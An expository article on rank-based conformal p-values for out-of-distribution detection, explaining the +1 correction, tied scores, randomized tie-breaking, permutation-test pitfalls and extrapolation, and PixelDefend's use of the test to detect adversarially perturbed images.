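# Out-of-distribution p-values from a finite reference set: the +1 correction and rank-based tests

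## Ranking a new input against known examples

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of judging whether a new input comes from the same probability distribution as a given collection of examples. Inputs that do are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. The task matters in machine learning because a model that is accurate on data like its training data may be inaccurate on other data. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs must label every picture as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate dogs from cats. Nothing in its training data could teach it that an airplane is neither. Smaller changes can also cause errors, such as images from a different hospital's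 scanner or speech in a different accent.

One common safeguard is a detector that runs alongside the model and flags unfamiliar inputs, so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them.

### Scores and alarm thresholds

A detector first computes a numerical score for the input, which is higher when the input looks more unusual. Some scores are the classifier's confidence in its top answer with the sign reversed, so that low confidence gives a high score. Others measure the distance from the new input to the training data, usually inside one of the network's internal layers. Still others use a generative model to estimate how probable the input is, and give less probable inputs higher scores. Papers in conformal prediction, the branch of statistics behind the method described here, call any of these a "nonconformity score".

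An anomaly score ranks inputs but does not determine the threshold for flagging them. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give the example of a collision event with a score of 17.5. The score alone does not show how often ordinary events score that high. A rule such as "flag everything above 15" therefore has an unknown false alarm rate, which is the probability that the detector flags an in-distribution input. According to Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, people often pick the threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot, and then cannot say how many normal inputs they will flag by mistake.

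Likelihoods have the same problem, although they look more like probabilities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a type of generative model, separately on two image collections: FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They scored images in bits per dimension, where a higher number means a less likely image. New FashionMNIST images averaged 2.958 under the first model, and new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 under the second. A score of 3.2 is therefore above average for the first model but below average for the second, so it can be interpreted only by comparison with ordinary data from the same source as the model's training data.

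### From a score to a p-value

Hypothesis testing offers a common scale. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the new input comes from the reference distribution. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. For a new input x with score s(x), Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, write the exact p-value as a tail probability:

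p_exact(x) = P( s(X) ≥ s(x) ), where X is a random draw from the reference distribution.

The p-value is the share of in-distribution inputs that would score at least as high as the new input. The user picks a level α in advance, such as 5%, and flags the input when the p-value is at most α. That choice caps the false alarm rate at α. The test's power is the probability that it flags an out-of-distribution input. Power depends on the score and on what those inputs are like, so the user cannot choose it directly.

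In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, in-distribution values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The score is the value itself. A new value of 2 has a p-value of about 0.023, because about 2.3% of in-distribution values are at least that high. A test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% false alarm rate, flags every value above 1.645. About 64% of OOD values are above that threshold, so the test's power is about 64%.

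With real data no one has the curve. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, the standard treatment of the method, note that the data distribution is unknown and that the scoring algorithm may be a black box, so the distribution of the scores is out of reach too. A finite sample has to stand in for it. The user collects n in-distribution examples, the reference set (many papers call it the calibration set), computes their scores s₁, …, sₙ, and sees how the new score ranks among them:

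p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1)

The added ones count the new input as a member of the reference group. Without them, an input more extreme than every reference example would get a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite sample can justify. By a short symmetry argument, they also keep the false alarm rate at or below α for any n and any score, provided the new input and the reference examples are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, as independent draws from one distribution are. Machine learning researchers usually call the result a conformal p-value.

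Suppose the reference set has nine examples, with these scores:

0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.7, 5.2

A new input scores 4.1. Only one of the nine reference scores, 5.2, is at least that high, so the count is 1 and p = (1 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.2. At the 10% level, the test does not flag the input. If it had scored 6.0, the count would have been 0 and the p-value 0.1, just low enough to flag it.

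The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the same rule as a threshold on the raw score. With the reference scores sorted from low to high, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the rule flags any input that scores above it. Here the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the ninth and largest score, 5.2.

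With n reference examples, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/(n + 1). For nine examples that is 0.1, so this detector would never flag an input at the 5% level, however unusual the input. A 5% test needs at least 19 reference examples, and a 1% test needs at least 99.

### Separate data for fitting and for reference

Most scoring functions must be fitted to in-distribution data. The standard procedure is to split the available examples in two, fit the scoring function on one part and keep it fixed from then on, and use the held-out part as the reference set. Bates and colleagues use equal halves to simplify the notation, but the method doesn't require an equal split.

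The two parts must be separate because a model tends to overfit, matching its training examples more closely than new ones from the same source, so an ordinary new input would tend to score higher than the training examples do. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that overfitting makes training scores a poor basis for comparison. In an extreme case, the score is the distance to the nearest training example. Every training example is at distance zero from itself, so if the training set were also the reference set, any new input that was not an exact copy of a training example would score higher than all of them. Each such input would receive the smallest attainable p-value, and the false alarm rate would be close to 100% at any level the test could use.

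Splitting the examples leaves fewer for fitting the detector, which can make the score worse, and fewer for the reference set, which makes the p-value coarser. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe resampling methods that use each example for both purposes by fitting the detector several times, each time leaving some examples out. These methods need more computation and lack the exact guarantee of the simple split. If a detector is already in service, its scores on a fresh batch of in-distribution examples can serve as the reference set without refitting.

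### Reading a small or a large p-value

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the input is in-distribution, so it cannot be the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the input has a 2% chance of being in-distribution, or a 98% chance of being OOD. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error first among common misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misunderstandings in every group, with this one among the most common.

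The probability that a flagged input is OOD depends on how common OOD inputs are, which the p-value does not measure. In the earlier example with normal curves, the test has a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 64%. If 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, the test catches about 64 of them and also flags about 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so only about one alarm in nine is correct. If half of the inputs were OOD, the same test with the same threshold would be right in about 93% of its alarms. Li and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular input is OOD also depends on the ratio between its probability under the OOD distribution and its probability under the familiar one, and a model of familiar data gives only the second.

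A small p-value means that the score would be unusual if all the assumptions held. The new input may well be the reason, but Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions together and does not show which one is false. For example, the reference examples may have come from an older camera than the one now in use, or somebody may have picked this input for testing because it looked odd.

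It is also a mistake to conclude from a large p-value that an input is familiar. A p-value of 0.6 means that the score is ordinary, but the input may still be foreign in some respect that the score does not measure. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common distance-based score to detect pictures of dogs. Dogs overlapped with cats in the network's internal representation, and a randomly chosen dog picture outscored a randomly chosen familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

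Their larger tests used scores based on the classifier's confidence. With the threshold set to pass 95% of in-distribution images (a 5% false alarm rate), these scores missed more than 60% of OOD images on average across fourteen image models, so the average power was below 40%. The scores did worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same setting, they missed over 95% of the examples from a different collection of sentence pairs, so they flagged OOD examples no more often than in-distribution ones.

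A score can rate OOD inputs as less unusual than familiar ones. When Nalisnick and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to the model trained on CIFAR-10, the images averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs, which means the model rated the house numbers as more likely on average. A rank test on improbability would give such images large p-values, because few reference photographs score lower than they do. In the example with normal curves, if the OOD values centred on −2 instead of 2, the 5% test would catch roughly one in 7,500 of them. Its false alarm rate would still be exactly 5%, because that guarantee holds for any score, but what the test detects depends on the score chosen.

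### Ranking a model's outputs

The same method can test a model's outputs instead of its inputs. Suppose someone claims that a system's outputs follow a particular distribution, and a tester can sample from that distribution independently. The tester uses these samples as the reference set, scores an output of the system, ranks it among the samples and computes p as before, then repeats this for many outputs.

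Here the distribution of p-values matters more than any single one. If the claim is true and no scores tie, each rank is equally likely. With nine reference samples, the possible p-values are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so 200 outputs should produce about 20 p-values at each level. Araz and Spannowsky recommend the same check for collider data. The p-values for genuine background events should look uniform, and a clear departure is evidence that the events and the reference set do not match. A test for uniformity also detects an excess of large p-values, so it can reveal outputs that score as too ordinary, which checking only for small p-values would miss.

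## Why adding one keeps the p-value valid

A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that it is at most t is no greater than t, for every t between 0 and 1. Flagging inputs whose valid p-value is at most α therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most α. We can prove that the rank p-value is valid using only symmetry and counting.

### Equal chances for every rank

The reference scores are s₁, …, sₙ, and the new score is sₙ₊₁. Under the null hypothesis, the n + 1 inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The scoring function comes from separate data and scores every input the same way, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

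Assume for now that no two scores are equal. In the earlier example, nine reference scores and a new score of 4.1 made ten numbers. Imagine that someone reads out the ten from largest to smallest, without saying which one belongs to the new input:

5.2, 4.1, 3.7, 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8

If the new input is in-distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. If it is the largest, p = 0.1, if it is the second largest, p = 0.2, and so on. In general, if the new score is the r-th largest of the n + 1, then r − 1 reference scores are above it and p = r/(n + 1). Every r from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely, so p is uniform on the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1.

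A test at level α flags the input when r is at most α(n + 1). Writing ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number,

false alarm rate = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the score. It requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose a hospital shuffles an archive of 1,000 scans, takes the first 99 as its reference set and treats the hundredth as the new input. The scans are not independent draws, because none can be drawn twice, but they are exchangeable, so the result holds. The probability is taken over draws of both the reference set and the new input, so the false-positive rate for one particular reference set can be higher or lower than α.

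### Tied scores

Real scores often tie. A classifier's confidence may round to exactly 1 for thousands of images, and a score that is a count takes only whole-number values. Ties make ranks ambiguous, but a counting argument still shows that the p-value is valid.

For each of the n + 1 inputs, let c be the number of inputs, including itself, whose scores are at least as high as its own. The new input's p-value is its c divided by n + 1. For any whole number k, at most k of the inputs can have a c of k or less.

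To see why, we can take the lowest-scoring input among those whose c is at most k, choosing any one if several tie. Every input in this group scores at least as high as the chosen input, so the chosen input's c is at least the size of the group. Its c is also at most k, so the group has at most k members.

Under the null hypothesis, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 items, so it falls in that collection with probability at most k/(n + 1). Setting k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ gives a false alarm rate of at most α, with or without ties. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) uses a weighted form of this inequality, taken from a 2012 paper by Harrison. In the weighted form, some comparisons can count for more than others, and the total weight of the items whose weighted count is α or less never exceeds α.

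For example, in a group of four scores, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the two 3s each have c = 2, the 2 has c = 3 and the 1 has c = 4, so the possible p-values are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. No input can get 0.25, so a test at the 25% level never raises a false alarm on this group. In the extreme case, a scoring function that gives every input the same number always produces p = 1, which is valid but detects nothing.

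The formula has to count reference scores equal to the new one as well as those above it. If it counted only higher scores and then added one, both 3s in the example would get a p-value of 0.25. Half of all in-distribution inputs would then get p-values of 0.25 or less, twice the permitted share.

### Why the actual rate can be below α

Statisticians call a test conservative when its actual false alarm rate is below the level the user chose. Ties are one cause, as in the example, and the other is that p can take only certain values. With 50 reference examples, p is a multiple of 1/51. The largest multiple that does not exceed 5% is 2/51, so a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of 3.9%.

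The gap disappears when α(n + 1) is a whole number and there are no ties. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, a paper on detecting disease clusters, lists 19, 99, 999 and 9,999 as numbers of simulated data sets that make a 5% test exact. The same numbers work for reference examples.

A larger reference set can therefore make the test stricter than the user intended. With 19 examples, a 5% test flags a new input that outscores all 19, and its false alarm rate is exactly 5%. With 38 examples, the test flags only an input that outscores all 38, because an input ranked second gets a p-value of 2/39, or 5.1%. The false alarm rate falls to 2.6%, and the test also detects fewer OOD inputs, because the highest of 38 scores is usually higher than the highest of 19. With 39 examples, an input ranked second gets 2/40, or exactly 5%, so the false alarm rate returns to 5%.

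### What happens without the added ones

Let B be the number of the n reference scores that are at least as high as the new one. The obvious p-value is the proportion B/n. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculate how often a test based on this p-value raises a false alarm when there are no ties.

Let u be the new input's exact p-value, the tail probability that B/n estimates. For an in-distribution input with a continuous score, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Once u is fixed, each reference score independently has probability u of being at least as high as the new one, so B has a binomial distribution. Averaging over u gives

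P(B = b) = ∫₀¹ C(n, b) uᵇ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵇ du = 1/(n + 1), for b = 0, 1, …, n,

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. The calculus confirms what symmetry has already established, since B is the new input's rank minus one and all n + 1 ranks are equally likely.

The uncorrected test flags the input when B/n ≤ α, which means when B is one of the values 0, 1, …, ⌊nα⌋. There are ⌊nα⌋ + 1 of these, so

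false alarm rate of B/n = (⌊nα⌋ + 1) / (n + 1).

With n = 20 reference scores and α = 5%, the uncorrected p-value is 0 when no reference score is as high as the new one and 0.05 when one is. Both outcomes trigger an alarm, and together they have probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the intended rate. The correction changes the two p-values to 1/21 and 2/21. Only the first is below 5%, so the false alarm rate is 4.8%.

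| Reference examples | Chosen level | Rate using B/n | Rate using (B + 1)/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 5.9% | 4.95% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5.1% | 4.995% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.0999% |

Whenever nα is a whole number, the uncorrected test's false-positive rate exceeds α by (1 − α)/(n + 1). At the 5% level with 1,000 examples, the excess is a tenth of a percentage point, which few users would notice. For a few choices of α the uncorrected test stays within its level, as the first row shows, but Phipson and Smyth find that with n = 20 its false-positive rate is generally too high for levels below 50%.

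The problem is worse at strict levels, because the uncorrected test's false alarm rate can never fall below 1/(n + 1). With 100 examples and α = 0.1%, an in-distribution input has one chance in 101 of outscoring the whole reference set. B/n is then zero, which is below any threshold, so the false alarm rate is about 1%, ten times the chosen level. The corrected p-value cannot go below 1/101, so it never raises an alarm at the 0.1% level. A hundred examples are too few for a test this strict. It needs at least 999, which bring the smallest possible corrected p-value down to 1/1000.

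### Thirty genes with a p-value of zero

The error became conspicuous in genetics, where one study may run tens of thousands of tests. A typical study measures the activity of many genes in two groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers, and computes for each gene a statistic that is large when the groups differ. To judge how large that statistic is, researchers use a permutation test, in which they repeatedly shuffle the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the people and recompute the statistic each time. If the gene has nothing to do with the disease, the true labelling is equivalent to another random shuffle, so its statistic is exchangeable with the shuffled ones, which serve as the reference scores.

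Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Suppose no gene is connected with the disease. For each gene, the true labelling has a 1/1,001 chance of giving a larger statistic than every shuffle, so about 30 genes will have an uncorrected p-value of exactly zero.

Researchers who run many tests normally use a stricter criterion, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value of zero stays zero when multiplied by 30,000, so the 30 genes remain significant under this or any other correction, at any level. With the +1 formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which becomes about 30 after the Bonferroni correction, so no gene passes. To pass at the 5% level, a gene needs a p-value of at most 0.05/30,000, or 1 in 600,000, which requires at least 599,999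 shuffles.

Even errors much smaller than these matter when there are many tests. In another of Phipson and Smyth's examples, a study runs 50,000 tests and understates each p-value by only 1/50,000. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level should keep the expected number of false findings to 0.05. The understatement raises this to about 1.05, because the error is twenty times the threshold for a single test.

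Phipson and Smyth wrote their paper after repeatedly seeing such p-values in the genomic literature and in public software. Other fields were affected too. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, also point to studies that used only 25 to 100 random shuffles, where the uncorrected proportion produces appreciably too many false alarms even without a multiple-testing correction. A monitor that screens thousands of inputs a day has the same problem as a genetic study that tests many genes.

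### The case for the uncorrected proportion

Not everyone accepted the correction. North, Curtis and Sham recommended it to geneticists in the *American Journal of Human Genetics* in 2002, and letters from Ewens and from Broman and Caffo challenged them in the same journal in 2003. The objection is that B/n is the unbiased estimate of the tail probability u, which means that it equals u on average over reference sets. The corrected value averages

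(nu + 1)/(n + 1) = u + (1 − u)/(n + 1),

which is always too high unless u = 1. With 99 reference examples and a true tail probability of 2%, it averages 2.98%. It seems odd to replace an estimate that is right on average with one that is known to be wrong.

The objection's arithmetic is correct, but an estimate that is right on average does not keep false alarms at the chosen rate, because an alarm depends on which side of α the estimate falls. Take 20 reference examples, a 5% level, and an in-distribution input whose true tail probability is 10%. A test that used the true probability would not flag this input, but the uncorrected test flags it if B is 0 or 1, which happens 39% of the time. Estimation errors also leave some inputs unflagged when their true tail probability is below 5%. But only 5% of in-distribution inputs are in that range, so the errors add more false alarms than they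 remove.

The corrected test flags the same input only when B = 0, which happens 12% of the time. However, it also misses some inputs that should be flagged. It fails to flag an input with a true tail probability of 1% in 18% of reference sets, compared with 2% for the uncorrected test. *Barnard's Monte Carlo Tests* (Marriott, 1979) describes this kind of test as having a "blurred" critical region, because a given value of the statistic is significant only with a certain probability. More reference examples reduce the blurring. With 999 of them, the corrected 5% test almost never flags an input with a tail probability of 10%.

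Phipson and Smyth reply to the estimation view by changing what the p-value refers to. The distribution of the score is unknown, but the distribution of B under the null hypothesis is uniform on 0, 1, …, n. If B itself is the test statistic, and small values count as extreme, then the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed b is

P(B ≤ b) = (b + 1)/(n + 1).

On this view, the formula gives an ordinary p-value for the rank, calculated without error, and is biased only as an estimate of u.

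So the two sides were answering different questions. Someone who wants to know how rare a particular score is should use B/n and report a margin of error. The margin is important when B = 0. If none of 100 reference scores is as high as the new one, the estimate is zero, but any tail probability up to about 3% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence. An OOD detector instead raises an alarm whenever a number falls below α, so it needs a number that keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. B/n does not guarantee this, but (B + 1)/(n + 1) does. Phipson and Smyth add that the corrected version takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to do without it even where the difference is small.

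### Breaking ties at random

Randomness can remove the conservatism that comes from ties and the grid. Let G be the number of reference scores strictly greater than the new one, let E be the number exactly equal to it, and let U be a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The randomized p-value is

p = (G + U(1 + E)) / (n + 1).

With U = 1 this is the usual +1 p-value, so the randomized version is never larger.

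To see why p is exactly uniform under the null hypothesis, suppose that m of the n + 1 scores, taken without labels, share some value and G are higher. The new input is one of those m with probability m/(n + 1). If it is, then 1 + E = m, and p is spread evenly over the interval from G/(n + 1) to (G + m)/(n + 1), which has length m/(n + 1). The intervals for the distinct values in the group fit together end to end to cover everything from 0 to 1, and p falls in each with probability equal to its length, so p is uniform over the whole range.

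In the group 3, 3, 2, 1, a new score of 3 gets a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.5, a 2 gets one between 0.5 and 0.75, and a 1 gets one between 0.75 and 1. The false alarm rate at the 25% level is exactly 25%, compared with zero for the ordinary version. With 38 reference examples and no ties, the randomized 5% test always flags an input that ranks first and flags one that ranks second 95% of the time. This raises the false alarm rate from 2.6% to 5%.

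The drawback of randomizing is that chance decides some cases. With nine reference examples, an input that outscores all of them gets p = U/10, so a 5% test flags it half the time, and a second run on the same input may reverse the decision. Hemerik and Goeman, who give the randomized p-value for permutation tests, call such tests less reproducible but do not object to the randomness itself, since the shuffles are random anyway. That defence is weaker for an OOD detector, which normally uses the same reference set for every input. If an operator can repeat the draw until the alarm goes away, the test is no longer valid. A very small randomized p-value can also mislead. With nine reference examples, a p-value of 0.001 reflects a low draw of U, since no score can provide evidence that strong against nine others.

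The ordinary version is usually preferable for a single alarm. Randomizing is more useful when an analyst wants to check whether many p-values are uniformly distributed, as in a test of a model's outputs, because ties would otherwise look like a departure from uniformity.

### Shuffles that repeat, and shuffles that do not compare fairly

In a permutation test, unlike a test against a set of separate reference examples, the corrected p-value can be slightly too large. Most programs draw each shuffle independently, so shuffles can repeat, and one may reproduce the original labelling. The test then counts the original twice, once as a shuffle at least as extreme as the observed result and once through the added one.

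Phipson and Smyth give the exact p-value. Suppose there are N distinct labellings, each with a different statistic, and the program draws m shuffles, of which b are at least as extreme as the original. Under the null hypothesis, the original is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the most extreme) to N. If its rank is j, each shuffle has probability j/N of being at least as extreme. The exact p-value is therefore the average, over j = 1, …, N, of the probability that a binomial count with m trials and success probability j/N is at most b.

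Two groups of five people have 252 distinct labellings. If none of 100 random shuffles is as extreme as the original labelling, the exact p-value is 0.0080 and the +1 formula gives 0.0099. If four are as extreme, the values are 0.0475 and 0.0495. The +1 formula always overstates the p-value, which makes the test conservative, and the gap shrinks as the number of possible labellings grows. With about 1,000 labellings, the formula overstates a p-value of 0.05 by around 2% of its value, and smaller p-values by a larger percentage.

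A more serious problem arises if the shuffles are not a fair comparison group, because adding one cannot fix that. Ramdas and colleagues give an example with four independent measurements from the same normal distribution, where the statistic is the sum of the first two. They compare the original order with two rearrangements. One swaps the first measurement with the third and the second with the fourth, and the other swaps the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both give the same statistic, the sum of the last two measurements. The original sum is larger half the time, and the formula then gives a p-value of (1 + 0)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. A valid p-value would be 1/3 or smaller at most a third of the time.

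Two of the three orderings give the same value of the statistic, so the three are not exchangeable, although they may appear to be. An OOD reference set made up of one photograph and its duplicate would fail in the same way, because a new in-distribution photograph would outscore both copies half the time and get a p-value of 1/3. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when a reference set has several hundred frames from a handful of videos and the new input comes from a different video. The formula counts every frame as a separate observation, although frames from one video largely repeat each other.

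According to Hemerik and Goeman, permutation tests avoid the problem if the rearrangements form a mathematical group, which means that undoing any of them, or performing one after another, always gives a rearrangement in the set. Random draws from a group also avoid the problem. Hemerik and Goeman criticise Phipson and Smyth for omitting this condition. The omission makes Phipson and Smyth's proof for permutation tests incomplete, but their argument for independent draws from the null distribution still holds.

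Hemerik and Goeman also give a method that doesn't require the rearrangements to form a group. It picks one rearrangement from the set at random and undoes it before applying each of the others, so that the observed order no longer has a special position. In the example with four measurements, the p-value is then valid, because it equals 1/3 with probability 1/6, 2/3 with probability 1/3, and 1 with probability 1/2. Ramdas and colleagues extend the method to rearrangements drawn with unequal probabilities.

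### Going below the smallest attainable p-value

A user who needs p-values smaller than 1/(n + 1) and cannot get more data may try to extrapolate. Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) develop such a method for permutation tests in *permApprox*, building on a 2009 proposal by Knijnenburg and colleagues. In microbiome or single-cell studies, every shuffle may require refitting a complex model, and 1,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.001.

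The method models the upper tail of the shuffled statistics with a smooth curve. It sets a high threshold, finds the share of shuffled statistics above it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. Extreme value theory shows that, above a high enough threshold, this family approximates the tails of a wide range of distributions. For an observed statistic that exceeds the threshold by y,

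p ≈ (share above the threshold) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ = 0 the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ). For example, if 50 of 1,000 statistics are above the threshold, the fitted σ is 1 and ξ is 0, then an observed statistic 8 units above the threshold gets p ≈ 0.05 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.000017. The rank formula could not go below 0.000999.

Earlier versions of the method could produce the zero p-values that the +1 correction removes. When the fitted ξ is negative, the curve ends at a finite point, −σ/ξ above the threshold, and anything beyond that point has probability zero. Peschel and colleagues prevent this by requiring the fitted curve to end a safety margin beyond the observed statistic. Too small a margin makes the calculation numerically unstable, while too large a margin gives overly conservative p-values. After trying simpler rules, they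 chose a formula with several tuned constants, including an extra term to correct p-values that were slightly too small in simulations.

An extrapolated p-value loses the guarantee that holds for every n. The symmetry argument uses only ranks, and an input that outscores the whole reference set has the same rank whether the margin is small or large. Distinguishing between such inputs requires assuming that the tail keeps its fitted shape beyond the observed scores. In the *permApprox* work, simulations with standard two-sample tests support the approximation, and a geneticist can check an important result by running more shuffles. Reference images or prompts are harder to get than new shuffles. Their scores may also have an irregular tail, for instance if a rare but legitimate kind of input scores far above the rest and the reference set contains none of it.

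### From shuffled labels to conformal prediction

Ronald Fisher described permutation tests in 1935, assuming that the statistician would go through every possible rearrangement of the data. This was rarely practical, since even two groups of 20 have more than 100 billion rearrangements. In 1957 Meyer Dwass proposed using a random sample of rearrangements instead, an alternative he called "almost obvious", and calculated bounds on how much power this could lose. George Barnard suggested the corresponding test with simulated data in 1963, in a comment on a paper by Maurice Bartlett about point processes.

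According to Phipson and Smyth, Dwass and Barnard each gave an expression for the exact p-value. Dwass's was hard to read and impractical to compute at the time, and Phipson and Smyth knew of no later paper that repeated it. They attribute the neglect partly to the success of the bootstrap and other resampling methods, which led statisticians to think of a resampled distribution as an estimate. Several textbooks gave the +1 formula, but many others recommended the plain proportion.

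Conformal prediction, developed in machine learning, uses the same formula. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, mainly to attach reliable error rates to predictions. The method tries each possible label for a new example, computes a rank p-value for the example with that label, and keeps the labels whose p-values are above α. With its correct label, the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, so the method discards the correct label with probability at most α. The book also covers the randomized version, under the name "smoothed p-values".

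Anomaly detection needs only part of this method, since there are no labels to try and a single p-value is enough to decide whether to raise an alarm. Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman developed this use from 2010 onwards, at first to find ships moving unusually in streams of vessel-tracking data. Bates and colleagues also trace the method back to tolerance regions, which Samuel Wilks, Abraham Wald and John Tukey studied in the 1940s. A tolerance region is a range, computed from a sample, that contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence.

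## PixelDefend and the detection of adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see. An early use of the +1 rank test in machine-learning security was to detect such images. In *PixelDefend* (2017, published at ICLR 2018), Song, Nowozin and colleagues proposed that adversarial images look normal to people but are improbable under the training distribution. Classifiers would then fail on them because the training data contained almost nothing like them. If so, a good estimate of an image's probability should reveal the alteration without any knowledge of the attack or the classifier.

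Grosse and colleagues had already applied a statistical test to adversarial images in 2017. Unlike the rank test, which needs only one suspect image, their test needed a large number at once.

### An image's likelihood, one value at a time

The probability estimate came from PixelCNN, a generative model. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. PixelCNN goes through them row by row. At each step it uses the numbers so far to give a probability to each of the 256 possible values of the next one. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities given to the values that actually occur:

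p(image) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

This product is extremely small, so researchers usually convert it to bits per dimension, −log₂ p(image) / 3072, which is higher for less likely images. A model that gave all 256 values equal probability at every step would score 8 on every image. PixelCNN averaged about 3.0 on new CIFAR-10 photographs.

Small differences on this scale correspond to huge differences in likelihood. An image that scores 3.1 is less likely than one that scores 3.0 by a factor of 2³⁰⁷, or about 10⁹². Ordinary photographs differ from one another by more than that, so a ratio this large doesn't by itself suggest that an image is unusual.

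### The permutation argument

Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on clean images and computed the likelihood of all N = 50,000 training images. For a new image, T is the number of training images whose likelihood is no higher, which means that their bits per dimension are at least as high. The p-value is the usual one:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

To justify it, they imagine exchanging the new image with the i-th training image. Let Tᵢ be the rank that this training image would get in the new image's place, which is the number of other images, now including the new one, whose likelihood is no higher than its own. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, they argue, then Tᵢ has the same distribution as T. The p-value is the share of all N + 1 ranks that are no higher than T, counting T itself:

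p = (1 + number of training images with Tᵢ ≤ T) / (N + 1)

A training image has Tᵢ ≤ T exactly when its likelihood is no higher than the new image's. There are T such images, so the two formulas give the same value.

Suppose four training images score 2.6, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.8 bits per dimension and a new image scores 3.5. Only one training image scores at least as high, so T = 1. The training images' own ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and only the last is at most 1. Both formulas give p = 2/5.

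### Five kinds of perturbation

The attacks targeted a ResNet, a standard type of image network, with 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Song and colleagues altered test images in five ways, changing no colour value by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3%. PixelCNN used no information about the attacks or the ResNet.

| Perturbation | How it alters the image | ResNet accuracy | Detection |
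|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Adds a random whole number from −8 to 8 to each value | 87% | Strong |
| Fast gradient sign method | Shifts each value in the direction that increases the classifier's error | 15% | Strong |
| Basic iterative method | Repeats that shift in smaller steps | 0% | Strong |
| DeepFool | Looks for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently | 6% | Weaker |
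| Carlini-Wagner | Searches for the smallest change that causes an error | 0% | Weaker |

PixelDefend presents its detection results as histograms of the p-values for each kind of image and as ROC curves, which show the share of altered images detected at each false alarm rate. The p-values should be uniform for in-distribution images. Detection was best for the first three perturbations, which make larger changes. The p-values for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were closer to uniform, but still clearly different from it.

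Random noise is especially easy to detect. A threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension would catch 9,874 of the 10,000 noisy test images (98.7%) and falsely flag 175 of the 10,000 clean originals (1.75%). The noise shifts each value by one of 17 equally likely amounts, which adds log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, of unpredictability per value. Apart from small effects at the ends of the colour scale, no model can average fewer bits than that on the noisy images, while the clean ones average 3.0.

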